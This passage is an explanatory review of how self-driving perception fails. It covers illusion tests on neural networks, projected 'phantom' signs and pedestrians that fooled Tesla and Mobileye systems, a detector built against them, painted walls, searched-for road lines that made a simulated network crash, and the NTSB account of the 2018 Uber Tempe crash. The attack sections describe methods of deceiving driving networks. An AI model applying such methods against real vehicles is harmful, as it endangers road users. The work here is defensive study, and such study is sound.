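Gerstenecker and colleagues argue that robustness in CARLA is necessary but not sufficient for robustness in the real world, and they don't claim that their results carry over directly to the road. Robustness in CARLA does seem necessary for networks trained there. The argument is less convincing for a network trained on real video, which might fail in the simulator only because the graphics differ from its training footage.

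The simulator's physics also causes problems. Bulat and colleagues considered 23 objects for their roadside test. Seven passed the checks made before the simulation started, but then tipped over, rolled, sank or fell through the road. The team removed them, but less careful researchers might have counted the resulting crashes as the network's mistakes.

The image benchmarks, by contrast, can use real cameras, light and objects, but nothing in the picture responds to the car. Ghosh and colleagues combine real road layouts with closed-loop driving, but their planners never see the images. Simulators that generate realistic camera views could close part of this gap. Bulat and colleagues consider that they require too much computation for the many repeated runs their method needs. Nobody has yet found a way to verify the size and position of every object in such a scene.

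## Tests with deceptive images

People often use "optical illusion" both for a wall with a road printed on it, like the one in Fail2Drive, and for a drawing in which two equal lines look unequal. The drawing fools the human eye, but the wall usually doesn't. Researchers have also used computers to find patterns that make a network fail, which may look to a person like a few stickers or skid marks. A network can cope with one of these kinds of image and fail on another.

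For a car, how the image changes the scene also matters. A photograph of a cyclist adds an object that isn't there, an image printed on a wall can hide a real one, and lines painted on the asphalt can change where the road seems to go.

### Illusions that also fool people

Akiyoshi Kitaoka's *Rotating Snakes* is a still picture of rings made of coloured segments, but most people see the rings turn. In *Illusory Motion Reproduced by Deep Neural Networks Trained for Prediction*, Watanabe, Kitaoka and colleagues (2018) tested whether a neural network would make the same mistake. They trained PredNet, which learns to predict the next frame of a video, on about 530,000 frames from cameras that visitors to Disney World wore on their caps. They then gave it 20 identical copies of the picture and measured the movement between the frames it predicted next.

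After training on about 400,000 frames, PredNet predicted that the rings would turn in the direction people see them turn. It predicted almost no rotation for a similar picture that people see as still.

The result held up only in part. Kirubeswaran and Storrs (2023), in *Inconsistent illusory motion in predictive coding deep neural networks*, reproduced it with a network that Watanabe's group had shared. They also trained ten more networks of the same design on the same videos, each from different random starting weights. Four predicted rotation in the direction that people see, one predicted the opposite direction, and five predicted little or no rotation. None of the ten predicted rotation in a grey version of the picture, although people still see it rotate. Human observers also varied in a 1979 study of a related pattern, where 41% of participants saw no motion, motion in the less common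 direction, or motion that kept changing direction.

Other work suggests that the overlap with human vision isn't a coincidence. In *Motion illusion-like patterns extracted from photo and art images*, Kobayashi, Kitaoka and colleagues (2022) gave such networks 1,500 images and found that the networks' predictions separated motion illusions from ordinary paintings and photographs. *Motion Illusions Generated Using Predictive Neural Networks Also Fool Humans* (2021) describes new patterns, made with the help of a predictive network, that people also see moving.

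PredNet doesn't drive, and roads rarely contain anything like the rotating snakes, so the large differences among the ten retrained networks are more useful for understanding driving. If driving networks vary as much, a company that retrains its network can't assume a deceptive picture will affect the new version as it did the old one.

Some of the newest driving systems are built on vision-language models, which have a different problem with illusions. In the Ebbinghaus illusion, two equal discs look unequal because large discs surround one and small discs surround the other. Many models correctly answer that the two are equal. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) altered 27 classic illusions so that the sizes, colours or angles really did differ, then asked 15 models the same questions.

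OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 91.7% on the original illusions and 4.5% on the altered ones. A model scored only if it correctly answered both a question ("are they the same?") and its reverse ("are they different?"), so random guessing would score about 25%. GPT-5's much lower score on the altered illusions suggests a systematic error. Sun and colleagues think the model had memorized the textbook answer and gave it whatever the picture showed. When they removed the surrounding pattern that creates the illusion, GPT-5 scored 96.6% on the original drawings and 52.2% on the altered ones. It evidently had some trouble with the altered sizes and angles even in plain drawings, but the drop was about twice as large with the familiar pattern present.

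The cause varied among the models. Claude Opus 4.1, from Anthropic, was more or less accurate depending on the size of the alteration, which suggests that the image had some influence on its answers. For Alibaba's Qwen models, removing the illusion made the drop larger, a sign that their main weakness was processing the image. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and none was being used to drive.

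A driving network built on such a model might recognise a familiar junction and plan for it as usual, even though roadworks had changed the lanes that morning. This is inferred from drawings of discs and lines, and training on driving might or might not remove the fault. *Illusion-Aware Visual Preprocessing and Anti-Illusion Prompting for Classic Illusion Understanding* (2026) proposes altering the drawings to remove the illusion, then asking the model a question suited to that type of illusion. To use this method, a car would first have to detect that the scene contained an illusion and identify its type.

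### Cyclists on the back of a van

In 2017, Cognata, a driving-simulator company, publicised a picture of a van with cyclists printed on its back. Image-recognition software had labelled the printed cyclists as real, according to MIT Technology Review's *This Image Is Why Self-Driving Cars Come Loaded with Many Types*. The example shows a labelling error, but not how a planner would respond to it.

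Mistaking cyclists printed on a van for real ones would probably be tolerable in most traffic, because a car that keeps a safe distance from the imaginary cyclists also keeps a safe distance from the van. The danger is that a camera image loses depth, so the system can misjudge how far away the cyclists are. If it reports cyclists 20 metres ahead and discards the van 10 metres ahead as a duplicate, the planner has 10 metres less to stop in than it calculates. A system that keeps both objects would brake for the nearer one.

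Cognata's chief executive, Danny Atsmon, used the picture to argue for several types of sensor, because each has its own weakness. Images can fool a camera, he said, while lidar can't sense glass and radar senses mainly metal. In the next tests, a car with a second type of sensor still braked for a picture.

### Projected people and signs

In *Phantom of the ADAS*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020) tested two commercial driver-assistance systems: Tesla's, in two versions of the Model X, and the Mobileye 630, which notifies the driver. They used "phantoms", images of objects projected or shown on a screen.

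In one test, Nassi and colleagues projected a picture of a pedestrian onto a closed road and drove a Tesla Model X towards it with the cruise control set to 18 mph (29 km/h). The car detected a person and automatically braked to 14 mph (23 km/h). Besides cameras, it had a forward radar and ultrasonic sensors, which can't detect a patch of light. Nassi and colleagues think that Tesla probably had the car act on the camera's detection as a precaution, even when no other sensor confirmed it.

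The test took place at low speed on a closed road, where slowing by 6 km/h harms nobody. On a motorway, the trade-off described earlier between missing people and stopping needlessly would apply to the same policy.

In another test, the team hid a stop sign in an advertisement and played it on a television, which stood in for a digital billboard on a closed campus road. A Model X on Autopilot, Tesla's more basic driver-assistance system, stopped in the middle of the road. The researchers say the sign was visible for 125 milliseconds in one account and 500 in another. Even at 500 milliseconds, a driver could miss the sign and not know why the car is stopping. The Mobileye device reported false road signs from both a projector and a screen.

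The team sent its findings to both companies. Mobileye replied that there was no flaw and "nothing of interest", because its system had seen an image of a street sign and recognised it. Tesla declined to comment on how a car behaves after someone manually changes its internal configuration, because the researchers had switched on an experimental feature for recognising stop signs. Tesla's objection limits what the billboard test shows about customers' cars at the time, but it doesn't explain why a Model X braked for the projected pedestrian.

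Mobileye's reply also has some merit. A real road sign is itself a flat picture, so a system that reads a good copy of one has read it correctly. But the system can't judge, as a person would, that a speed limit sign doesn't belong on a tree.

### A detector for phantoms

Nassi and colleagues built a detector called GhostBusters to supply some of that judgement. When a car's software finds a road sign, four small networks each examine one aspect of it:

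- The light network checks brightness, because a projected sign usually gives off more light than a real one reflects.
- The surface network looks for bricks, leaves or other textures showing through the sign.
- The context network receives only the sign's surroundings, with the sign itself blanked out, and judges whether a sign belongs there.
- The depth network uses the way points shift between frames as the car moves, which differs between a flat surface and a scene with depth.

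A fifth network combines the internal features of the other four and decides whether the sign is real. Each of the four fails in some cases, so they have to complement one another. For example, depth gives little help with a sign projected onto a smooth wall, because a real sign is also flat, but the sign's odd location may show that it is fake.

The researchers collected images of real signs while driving through a city at night, and images of phantoms that they projected onto nine different surfaces. On 5,108 test images, GhostBusters caught 99.4% of the phantoms without rejecting any real sign. A single network they trained for the same task caught 97.6%. Adding GhostBusters to seven existing sign detectors cut the phantoms' average success rate from about 90% to below 1%. The check took just over a millisecond per sign, so it would hardly delay braking.

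Rejecting a real stop sign is the more dangerous mistake for such a detector, and the test is too small to show how rare that mistake is. Even if all 5,108 images had shown real signs, finding no errors would be compatible with a true error rate of about 1 in 1,700, and a large fleet passes far more signs than that every minute. The researchers also set the decision threshold so that the detector would not reject any real sign in the test. Results could differ in daylight or rain, and the test did not include people. If a similar detector wrongly rejected a real pedestrian, the car might not brake.

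### Mark Rober's painted wall

In March 2025, Mark Rober, a former NASA engineer who makes popular science videos, published a test called *Can You Fool a Self Driving Car?* It compared a Tesla Model Y, which relied on cameras, with a Lexus RX that carried a Luminar lidar system. Electrek's *Everyone's missing the point of the Tesla Vision vs. LiDAR* lists the tests each car faced with a child-sized dummy, including ones in which the dummy stood in the road, ran out suddenly, or appeared in fog or rain.

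*Tesla's Autopilot Fooled by Wile E. Coyote, Engineer Mark Rober* (Rivard, 2025) reports that the Tesla, with Autopilot on, avoided the dummy in clear conditions, whether the dummy was standing still or moving. The car failed in the simulated rain and fog. According to the journalist Tangermann, it also drove through a styrofoam wall painted to look like the road ahead, while the Lexus passed all the tests. The wall attracted most of the attention, but the rain and fog results matter more for ordinary driving, since drivers meet both every year.

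Critics soon attacked the video. The Express Tribune quotes one who claimed that no assistance system was on when the car hit the wall, that Rober never used Tesla's Full Self-Driving, and that the video was meant to promote Luminar. Electrek's *Tesla fans expose Tesla’s own shadiness in attempt to defend Autopilot crash* reports that Autopilot was on but switched itself off less than a second before the impact.

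Autopilot switched off too late for that to have caused the crash. At 15 m/s (54 km/h), for example, a car with the half-second delay and 6 m/s² of braking used earlier needs about 26 metres to stop, so the system has to command the brakes at least 1.75 seconds before the car would reach the wall. When Autopilot switched off, a car at that speed could no longer have stopped in time.

The critics' objection to the choice of system was stronger. Rober tested Autopilot, so his result is weak evidence about the end-to-end network behind Full Self-Driving. The two cars also differed in much more than their sensors. The Lexus test shows that a car with lidar can stop for such a wall, but a comparison of one car of each type can't separate the effect of the lidar from that of the software.

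### The same test with newer software

Within ten days, the YouTuber Kyle Paul had repeated the wall test with Full Self-Driving on. PetaPixel's *YouTuber Tests Whether Tesla Cybertruck is Fooled by Giant Photo* (2025) reports that he used a 2022 Model Y and a 2025 Cybertruck, and braked manually whenever a car failed to react. A truck held up his wall, so a car couldn't have driven through it unharmed.

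The Model Y, which had Tesla's older Hardware 3 computer and software version 12.5.4.2, failed on every run, according to InsideEVs. The Cybertruck, with the newer Hardware 4 and version 13.2.8, detected the wall and stopped, Futurism reports.

Paul was certain that the Model Y would have hit the wall, partly because its screen didn't show one. The screen is imperfect evidence of what the driving network was about to do, and because he braked on every run, the tests don't show whether the network would have reacted late. Still, a driver can't safely wait to find out, and a system that needs its driver to brake hard on every run has failed as driver assistance.

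The Cybertruck's success shows that a car without lidar can detect such a wall. One way to do so is to use motion. As a car approaches a flat picture, everything in the picture appears to grow at the same rate, whereas on a real road near things grow faster than distant ones. When the car moves from 30 to 25 metres from the wall, every painted object grows by 20%. Over the same 5 metres on a real road, a marking 15 metres ahead would grow by 50% and a stationary car 60 metres ahead by only 9%.

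Paul's test can't show whether the Cybertruck's network used this cue. The network might have detected the wall from its edges, or from a mismatch between the printed sky and the real one. The two cars had different computers, software and bodies, so the test also can't show which of these explains the different results. Tesla has since moved to version 15, and a handful of runs with older software can't show how often the new version would stop.

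### Lines on a simulated road

*Attacking vision-based perception in end-to-end autonomous driving models* (Boloor, Garimella and colleagues, 2020) examines patterns that a computer chose because they made a network fail. Searching for such patterns reverses training, because the search keeps the network's weights fixed and changes the scene to make the errors larger.

The patterns were black lines on the road in the CARLA simulator. People would take them for skid marks or traces of roadworks and drive over them. Boloor and colleagues mainly tested an end-to-end network that had learned by imitating human driving and steered from one camera. They chose routes that it normally drove with few errors. Their program painted two lines, let the network drive, and used the result to choose the next pattern. The table shows the results of 600 runs on each type of road with the most effective version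 of this search.

| Road | Crossed into the opposite lane | Left the road | Collided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left bend | 99.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Straight | 77.3% | 9.3% | 7.5% |
| Right bend | 100% | 99.2% | 95.2% |

The car crossed out of its lane more often on bends than on straight roads, but only right bends led to collisions in most runs. To find out why, Boloor and colleagues traced the network's strongest internal features back to the pixels that produced them. On a normal right bend, the network followed the double yellow line and steered right, with an output of +0.58. With the black lines on the road, the strongest features came from those lines, and the network steered left (−0.18). The features resembled those from an ordinary left bend, where a kerb lies across the view and the network steers left to avoid it.

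The network apparently mistook the paint for a kerb. Cars in the simulator drive on the right, so a car that steers left on a right bend crosses the opposite lane and leaves the road on the far side. On a straight road, the network often recovered from a swerve because its training had included starts from random positions in the lane. The kerb explanation is plausible, but it is based on inspecting single frames, and Boloor and colleagues present it as speculation.

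A shortcut of the kind described earlier would produce this error. In training, a dark edge across the view had predicted a left turn, and the network could minimise its loss without detecting whether the edge had any height. Lidar could supply that information, since a kerb, unlike paint, stands above the road. However, TransFuser++'s collisions with the wall in Fail2Drive show that a network may not use it.

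Harmful lines make up a far larger share of the search's runs than they would of the marks on a real road, because the search kept returning to patterns like those that had already worked. The percentages in the table therefore don't measure the chance that a random skid mark will cause a crash. An earlier version of the study, *Simple Physical Adversarial Examples against End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models* (Boloor, He and colleagues), had found driving straight "rather robust". The later study searched a larger range of patterns more efficiently and found failures in driving straight too, so a network may withstand a search only because the search was weak.

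Boloor and colleagues also looked for painted lines that would make the car take the wrong road at a junction without crashing. They succeeded for five of the six combinations of intended and actual route, in 1.4% to 25.9% of runs. In those runs, the lines overrode the correct navigation command, which the network received throughout.

The network was small by current standards and steered from one frame at a time, so a newer one that uses video and several cameras may react differently. However, Boloor and colleagues cite a 2019 demonstration on a real car, in which Tencent's Keen Security Lab used stickers on the road to make Tesla's Autopilot detect a lane marking that didn't exist.

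### Deceptive images without an attacker

Tesla owners have posted videos in which the car's screen shows the moon as a yellow traffic light, or shows traffic lights carried by a lorry as working signals. The videos suggest that a car can misread a scene even when nobody has tried to deceive it. They can't establish how often this happens, because owners share the strange moments and not the thousands of uneventful hours. A wrong symbol on the screen also doesn't always change how the car drives. Motion should help the car tell the moon from a traffic light, because a real light grows in the image as the car approaches and the moon doesn't.

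Some types of deceptive image are more common on the road than others. Pictures of people on buses, vans and posters are common in any city, as are skid marks and lines of tar. But someone has to project an image of a pedestrian or build a wall with a road painted on it, and Futurism notes that Tesla drivers don't encounter such walls day to day.

The main risk from common pictures is that a network will see objects that aren't there. The networks in Fail2Drive largely ignored a child on an advertisement, but even a very low rate of needless braking would produce many stops across a large fleet. Suppose a car passes 100 pictures of people a day and brakes hard for one in 100,000 of them. It would make one such stop about every three years, while a fleet of a million cars would make 1,000 a day. If one stop in 500 injured someone, as in the earlier example, that would be two injuries a day.

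Nobody has published how often deceptive images fool current cars in traffic. Incident databases are a poor substitute because they can mix demonstrations with events on the road. OECD's *Tesla Autopilot Vulnerability Exposed in Demonstration Tests* (2025), for example, classes Rober's staged test as an AI incident.

Pictures that hide a real obstacle are much rarer than pictures that add a false one, but a driving system can also miss a real obstacle without any picture, when the obstacle matches what is behind it. In a crash described by MIT Technology Review, a Tesla on Autopilot failed to distinguish a lorry's trailer from the bright sky and drove into it, killing the driver.

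## The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe

Just before 10 p.m. on 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted the car, a Volvo XC90, with its own driving system, and a human operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The road was dry, the street lights were on and nothing blocked the view. The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 107 metres away, but the software never braked hard.

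The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates serious crashes in the United States and makes recommendations, but it cannot order recalls. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) is its final report on the crash, and its *Vehicle Automation Report* focuses on the software. Both rely on data that Uber supplied. Investigators could check Uber's data on the car's speed and movements against Volvo's built-in recorders, but only Uber's logs showed how the software had labelled Herzberg.

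Some figures still in circulation come from the NTSB's *Preliminary Report* of May 2018, which Fortune (2018) and other outlets covered. It put the first detection at about 6 seconds before impact and the recognition of an emergency at 1.3 seconds. The final figures, used below, are 5.6 and 1.2 seconds. The preliminary report listed the labels as unknown object, vehicle and bicycle, in that order, while the final report starts with "vehicle". The difference probably arose because the radar produced the first label. The lidar's labels began with an unknown object.

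### From first detection to emergency

Uber's software handled the stages of driving separately. A lidar on the roof, eight radars and eleven cameras fed a perception stage, which tracked each object and labelled it as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other", meaning unknown. A prediction stage then gave most objects a goal that depended on the label. For example, the goal of a vehicle in a traffic lane was generally to continue along that lane. The prediction stage combined the goal with the object's earlier positions to predict a path. If that path crossed the car's own, the planner changed the car's speed or direction.

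Herzberg was walking from the central reservation towards the right-hand side of the road. She had to cross the start of two left-turn lanes and then the left through lane to reach the right through lane, where the car was.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | What the software knew of her movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None; not in the car's path | The radar estimated a speed |
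| 5.2 | Other (lidar) | Stationary; not in the car's path | Treated as a new object, with no history and no speed |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary; not in the car's path | Label changed, history dropped |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the left lane, beside the car | Label kept, so a short history was available |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switched several times between vehicle and other | Switched between stationary and along the left lane | History dropped at every switch |
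| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary; not in the car's path | Label changed, history dropped |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane, beside the car | Label kept, so a very short history was available |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary; partly in the car's path | Label changed, history dropped |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path | Label changed, history dropped, but the software assigned a goal |

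Throughout this time, the car was travelling at between 43 and 45 mph (69 to 72 km/h). The system detected something at every step in the table, so Herzberg was never a missed object in the ordinary sense. A metric that counted any box in the right place as a correct detection would have rated the system highly until the car hit her.

### What a change of label erased

Whenever the perception stage changed an object's label, the prediction stage stopped using the object's earlier positions. If the new label was "vehicle" or "bicycle", the software could still predict that the object would follow its lane. If the label was "other", the software assigned the object no goal and treated it as stationary. It did not consider such an object a possible obstacle unless it was already directly in the car's path.

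The NTSB's measurements show roughly how much information this threw away. Herzberg had just entered the left through lane 3.9 seconds before impact and was partly in the car's lane at 1.5 seconds. The left through lane was 4.1 metres wide, so she was walking at about 1.7 metres per second and moved more than 7 metres across the road between the first detection and the recognition of an emergency. A list of her positions would have shown someone steadily approaching the car's lane. But 2.5 seconds before impact, the software had used the label "bicycle" for only a tenth of a second, in which she had moved about 17 centimetres.

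Besides losing the history, the software assumed that vehicles and bicycles travel along their lane. At 3.9 and 2.5 seconds before impact, it had a little history but still predicted, because of that assumption, that she would travel along the left lane. A longer history might have outweighed the assumption, but the published description doesn't show how much weight the software gave each one.

The software also assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crossing. It could predict that such a person would cross the road only from their measured speed, and only if it kept labelling them as a pedestrian. Uber's operators trained for people crossing mid-block and told investigators that they routinely met them, so the company had good reason to expect this situation.

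In one passage, the NTSB says that the system never labelled Herzberg a pedestrian because she was crossing where there was no crosswalk. Elsewhere it says that the software could identify pedestrians in such places but wouldn't assign them the goal of crossing. The missing goal explains a wrong path better than a wrong label, and neither document explains what about her appearance led the classifier to mislabel her. A person seen side-on behind a bicycle combines features of two classes. Adding a crossing goal for pedestrians would have made no difference on its own that night, because the software never labelled her as one.

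The label "other" at least avoided forcing Herzberg into a known class, but the later stages handled it badly. At 1.5 seconds before impact, when she was partly in the car's lane, the software took her for a stationary unknown object and planned to pass on her right, the direction she was walking. Three tenths of a second later, the planned path was no longer clear.

### One second without braking

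The software now detected an emergency, which Uber defined as a situation where preventing a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² or changing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. It then suppressed its own braking for one second. During that time, it was supposed to check whether the danger was real and look for another path, or the operator could take over. It did not warn the operator when the second began.

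Uber told investigators that it had added the delay because it worried that false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently. This is the trade-off described earlier between missing people and stopping needlessly. Uber dealt with it by relying on the operator to recognise real emergencies without help.

After the second had passed, the car would brake up to the software's limits if that could still prevent the collision. If it couldn't, the car would sound a warning and slow down gently. The software wouldn't brake hard just to make an unavoidable collision less severe.

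The car could no longer avoid hitting Herzberg within those limits. At 0.2 seconds before impact, the warning sounded and the software planned a gentle slowdown. The operator turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, which switched the system off, and the logs don't show whether the slowdown had begun by then. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph (63 km/h). It had been slowing since shortly before the emergency, but only for a planned right turn at the next junction.

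The NTSB accepted that briefly suppressing a planned manoeuvre may be reasonable in a system under development, because such a system will make errors. It objected to combining that delay with a rule against braking hard merely to lessen a crash. The car would have braked hard for Herzberg only if both rules had been removed. With only the delay removed, the software would still have calculated 1.2 seconds before impact that the crash was unavoidable, and would have sounded its warning and begun slowing the car gently one second sooner.

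### What braking could still have done

A simple calculation gives an idea of what was at stake in that second. It is an illustration and not one of the NTSB's findings. Suppose that the car travels at a steady 43 mph (19.22 m/s) until it brakes, and that the brakes then immediately slow it at 7 m/s². If they act 1.2 seconds before the original impact, the car is 23.07 metres from Herzberg and hits her at

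√(19.22² − 2 × 7 × 23.07) ≈ 6.8 m/s

or about 25 km/h (15 mph). If they act only 0.2 seconds before, 3.84 metres remain and the impact speed is about 17.8 m/s, or 64 km/h (40 mph). This is slightly higher than the real impact speed because the real car had already slowed a little for the turn.

In the first case, the car would also have arrived about 0.6 seconds later. Herzberg would have walked about a metre farther in that time, which might have taken her most of the way past the front of the car.

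Even if its rules had allowed it to try, Uber's software could not have reached a deceleration of 7 m/s² before the impact. It limited how fast braking could build up to 5 m/s³, so reaching 7 m/s² would have taken 1.4 seconds, longer than it had left. Under that limit, braking from 1.2 seconds before impact would have reduced the impact speed only to about 54 km/h. Uber later raised the limit to 20 m/s³, which would have reduced the speed to about 35 km/h by the same calculation.

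The car could do better than any of these. Police tests on the same stretch of road found that it could slow at an average of 0.92 g, or about 9 m/s². At that rate, if the brakes had acted without any delay, it would have stopped in 20.5 metres, just short of Herzberg. A delay of 0.15 seconds would have used up the remaining distance.

A correct prediction even slightly earlier would have helped more than harder braking. The car was travelling at 44.6 mph 2.5 seconds before impact, when it was nearly 50 metres from the point of impact. It could have stopped in about 42 metres without exceeding either of Uber's original limits. The software had just labelled Herzberg a bicycle. Even with that wrong label, the car could have stopped for her if the software had predicted that the bicycle was crossing the road.

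### The brakes that Uber switched off

The XC90 came from the factory with City Safety, Volvo's system for warning the driver and braking automatically for vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists. City Safety switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. According to both companies, Volvo's and Uber's radars used the same frequencies and would probably have misread each other's signals, and the brake unit could not prioritize one of two competing commands.

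Volvo simulated how its City Safety system would have responded, using 20 variations of Herzberg's speed and crossing angle. The warning would have come 2.5 seconds before impact and the automatic braking 1.4 seconds before. The simulated car avoided her in 17 variations, often because it slowed enough to give her time to get out of the way, and hit her at less than 10 mph (16 km/h) in the other three.

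Volvo had an interest in this result, and its simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. The crash was also at the limit of what City Safety could handle, because its pedestrian function worked only up to 43 mph, almost exactly the car's speed when the simulated braking began. According to the NTSB, that function could cut the car's speed by at most 28 mph, which from 43 mph would leave 15 mph rather than less than 10.

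Independent tests give the simulation some support. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course, using the same model of Volvo at the same speed and a moving dummy with a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it. The European safety programme Euro NCAP found that a 2017 Volvo S90 with the same generation of the technology avoided an adult dummy crossing its path at speeds up to 60 km/h (37 mph), somewhat slower than the car in Tempe was travelling. The NTSB was more cautious than Volvo, concluding that the factory system might have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

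City Safety had no lidar or detailed map and was much simpler than the system Uber was testing. It was able to do better here because it could apply the brakes independently and was programmed to do so. Uber had replaced it with software that was less likely to brake in an emergency.

### The operator and the company

The operator was the last safeguard, but in-car video shows that she spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her personal phone. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. She last looked down about 6 seconds before impact, just before the radar detected Herzberg, and looked up with about one second left. Streaming service records show that her account was playing a television programme for the whole trip.

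An attentive operator would probably have had enough time to react. Four days after the crash, a police officer driving the same car in the same lighting could see a colleague with a bicycle at the edge of the left-turn lane from 194 metres before the crash site. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond, allowing for the possibility that drivers leaving a bend may not look outside their own lane. The dashcam footage is misleadingly dark. Herzberg appears in it only about 2 seconds before impact, but investigators who visited the road at the same time of night could see much farther than the footage shows.

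But the way Uber organised the job made this failure likely. The operator had completed the route 73 times under computer control. The NTSB cites decades of research on automation complacency, the tendency of people to monitor a system less carefully when it rarely fails. Improving a system without making it reliable enough to drive alone can therefore make its supervisor worse at catching the remaining errors. Driver assistance in private cars has the same problem, and the drivers who supervise it get no training.

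Until the autumn of 2017, each car also carried a second person, who recorded unusual events on a laptop. To run more cars, Uber then removed the second person and gave the task to the operator, who could do it on a simpler tablet. The cars had cameras facing the operators, but Uber rarely reviewed the recordings. In the reviews it did between April 2017 and February 2018, it found 18 operators breaking its phone rules and dismissed nine of them. Investigators found no sign that anyone had checked the recordings of the operator in Tempe before the crash. Uber's self-driving group employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety division or dedicated safety manager.

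### Probable cause and recommendations

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It found that Uber contributed to the crash by assessing safety risks inadequately, overseeing operators ineffectively and lacking measures against their complacency, all of which it attributed to a poor safety culture. It also listed two other factors: Herzberg crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona did not oversee testing sufficiently.

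The NTSB doesn't name the perception error in its statement of probable cause. It treats the error as something that developers of an unfinished system should expect, and in separate findings it criticises Uber for failing to manage the risk. This is a sensible way to investigate a test programme, but it makes the probable cause a poor guide to which part of the software failed. Someone who read only that statement could conclude that the operator's phone use alone caused the crash.

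Bruce Landsberg, the board's vice chairman, added a statement calling the crash "predictable and avoidable". He called both the operator and Uber's managers complacent, the managers because they had removed the second person when testing seemed to be going well.

The NTSB made six recommendations:

- It asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets US vehicle safety standards and can order recalls, to require a safety self-assessment from anyone testing an automated driving system on public roads.
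- It asked NHTSA to evaluate those assessments continuously and check that they include suitable safeguards, such as monitoring the operator's attention.
- It asked Arizona to require an application for testing that explains how the developer will manage the risk of crashes and inattentive operators.
- It asked Arizona to have a group of experts review each application before the state grants a permit.
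- It asked the association of US motor vehicle administrators to tell other states about the crash and encourage them to adopt the same two requirements.
- It asked Uber to finish setting up a formal safety management system.

These recommendations address how companies test and who checks them, not how a system should track or label objects. The NTSB acknowledged that a standard measure of perception would be difficult to develop. Self-assessments were voluntary at the time, and 16 companies had submitted one, while 62 held permits to test in California. Arizona suspended Uber's testing eight days after the crash, but when the final report appeared, other developers could still test there with an operator in the car under the same rules as before.

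### The criminal case

NTSB investigations don't determine legal liability, which the courts dealt with separately. Uber quickly settled with Herzberg's family, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article from the Arizona State Law Journal. Prosecutors charged the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide in September 2020. KTNV, a Las Vegas television station, reports that the charge carried a minimum of one year in prison.

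On 28 July 2023, Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, as NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment in pedestrian death* (2023) reports. The offence was an "undesignated felony", which the court could reclassify as a misdemeanour if she completed her probation.

The safety driver's lawyers disputed part of the NTSB's account. Fox News reports that they claimed she was looking at a messaging app used by Uber's employees while the television programme was playing. She wasn't watching the road on either account, but the video alone doesn't settle which screen she was watching. The camera inside the car recorded where she was looking, but the phone in the console was out of its view.

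The guilty plea established the supervisor's criminal responsibility. It does not show whether the software was adequate, because a driving system can be badly designed even when its supervisor has broken the law.

### Was end-to-end learning to blame?

The car in the Tempe crash used a modular pipeline, although people sometimes cite the crash as a warning about end-to-end learning. Investigators reconstructed the car's errors from the labels and predicted paths in its logs. The car used radar and lidar as well as cameras. Radar made the first detection, and lidar produced almost all the labels that followed.

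Machine learning may still have been responsible for the unstable labels. The NTSB mentions that developing such systems relies on machine learning, but doesn't describe the classifier. The later steps are much better documented, and Uber chose them by design. Its system dropped an object's history when the label changed, treated unknown objects as stationary and delayed braking for a second. A better classifier might have avoided triggering these rules that night, but they would still have been in place for other objects it couldn't identify.

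Supporters of end-to-end learning could cite the crash as evidence for their approach. The interface between perception and planning lost critical information, a problem Elluswamy also described in Tesla's old modules. An end-to-end network might have kept the evidence that something was moving across the road.

But after the crash, Uber fixed this fault without abandoning its pipeline, by changing the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes. An end-to-end network that had rarely seen a person push a bicycle across a dark road might also have driven on. The car in Tempe didn't use an end-to-end network, so the crash can't show whether one would have done better or worse.

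The crash does support a narrower point, that switching an object's label between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle" is dangerous only if each switch deletes the planner's record of where the object is going. The simulated motorway crashes described earlier involved a similar loss of history, so the problem isn't unique to Uber. Hybrid networks that output and track objects could have it too, if their tracking depends on the label in the same way.

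A single crash can't show how often this happens. Uber's fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times, but the NTSB doesn't report how many people crossed in front of the cars on those trips, how often the system changed the labels it gave them, or how often an operator had to brake. The company's records list 37 earlier crashes and incidents under computer control, and in 33 of them another vehicle ran into Uber's. In one of the other four, the test car struck a bent cycle-lane post that leaned into its path, which suggests that the system had failed to avoid an unusual obstacle before the crash that killed Herzberg.

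### Uber's claim about its later software

Uber simulated the crash again with software from September 2018. Uber reported that the new version identified Herzberg as a pedestrian 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and predicted that she would cross the car's path. It said the car would have started braking more than 4 seconds before impact and avoided her. The braking part of this claim is plausible, because a car travelling at 45 mph (20 m/s) can stop within 80 metres by slowing at a steady 2.5 m/s², well within the old limits.

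The claim is weaker as evidence about perception. Uber ran the test itself and knew which scene the software had to pass. The NTSB reports the result as Uber's statement and doesn't describe any independent repetition. A successful replay shows only that the new software handled one recording. It may be no better than the old version at handling a person with a wheelchair or a shopping trolley.

The replay also can't show which change produced the different result. The new software kept an object's history, allowed for pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks, no longer delayed its braking and could brake hard to soften a crash. One or more other changes evidently led it to label Herzberg correctly, which the old version never did. Testing the old classifier with the new tracking rule would have shown whether a car can respond safely when its labels keep changing, but neither document mentions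 such a test.

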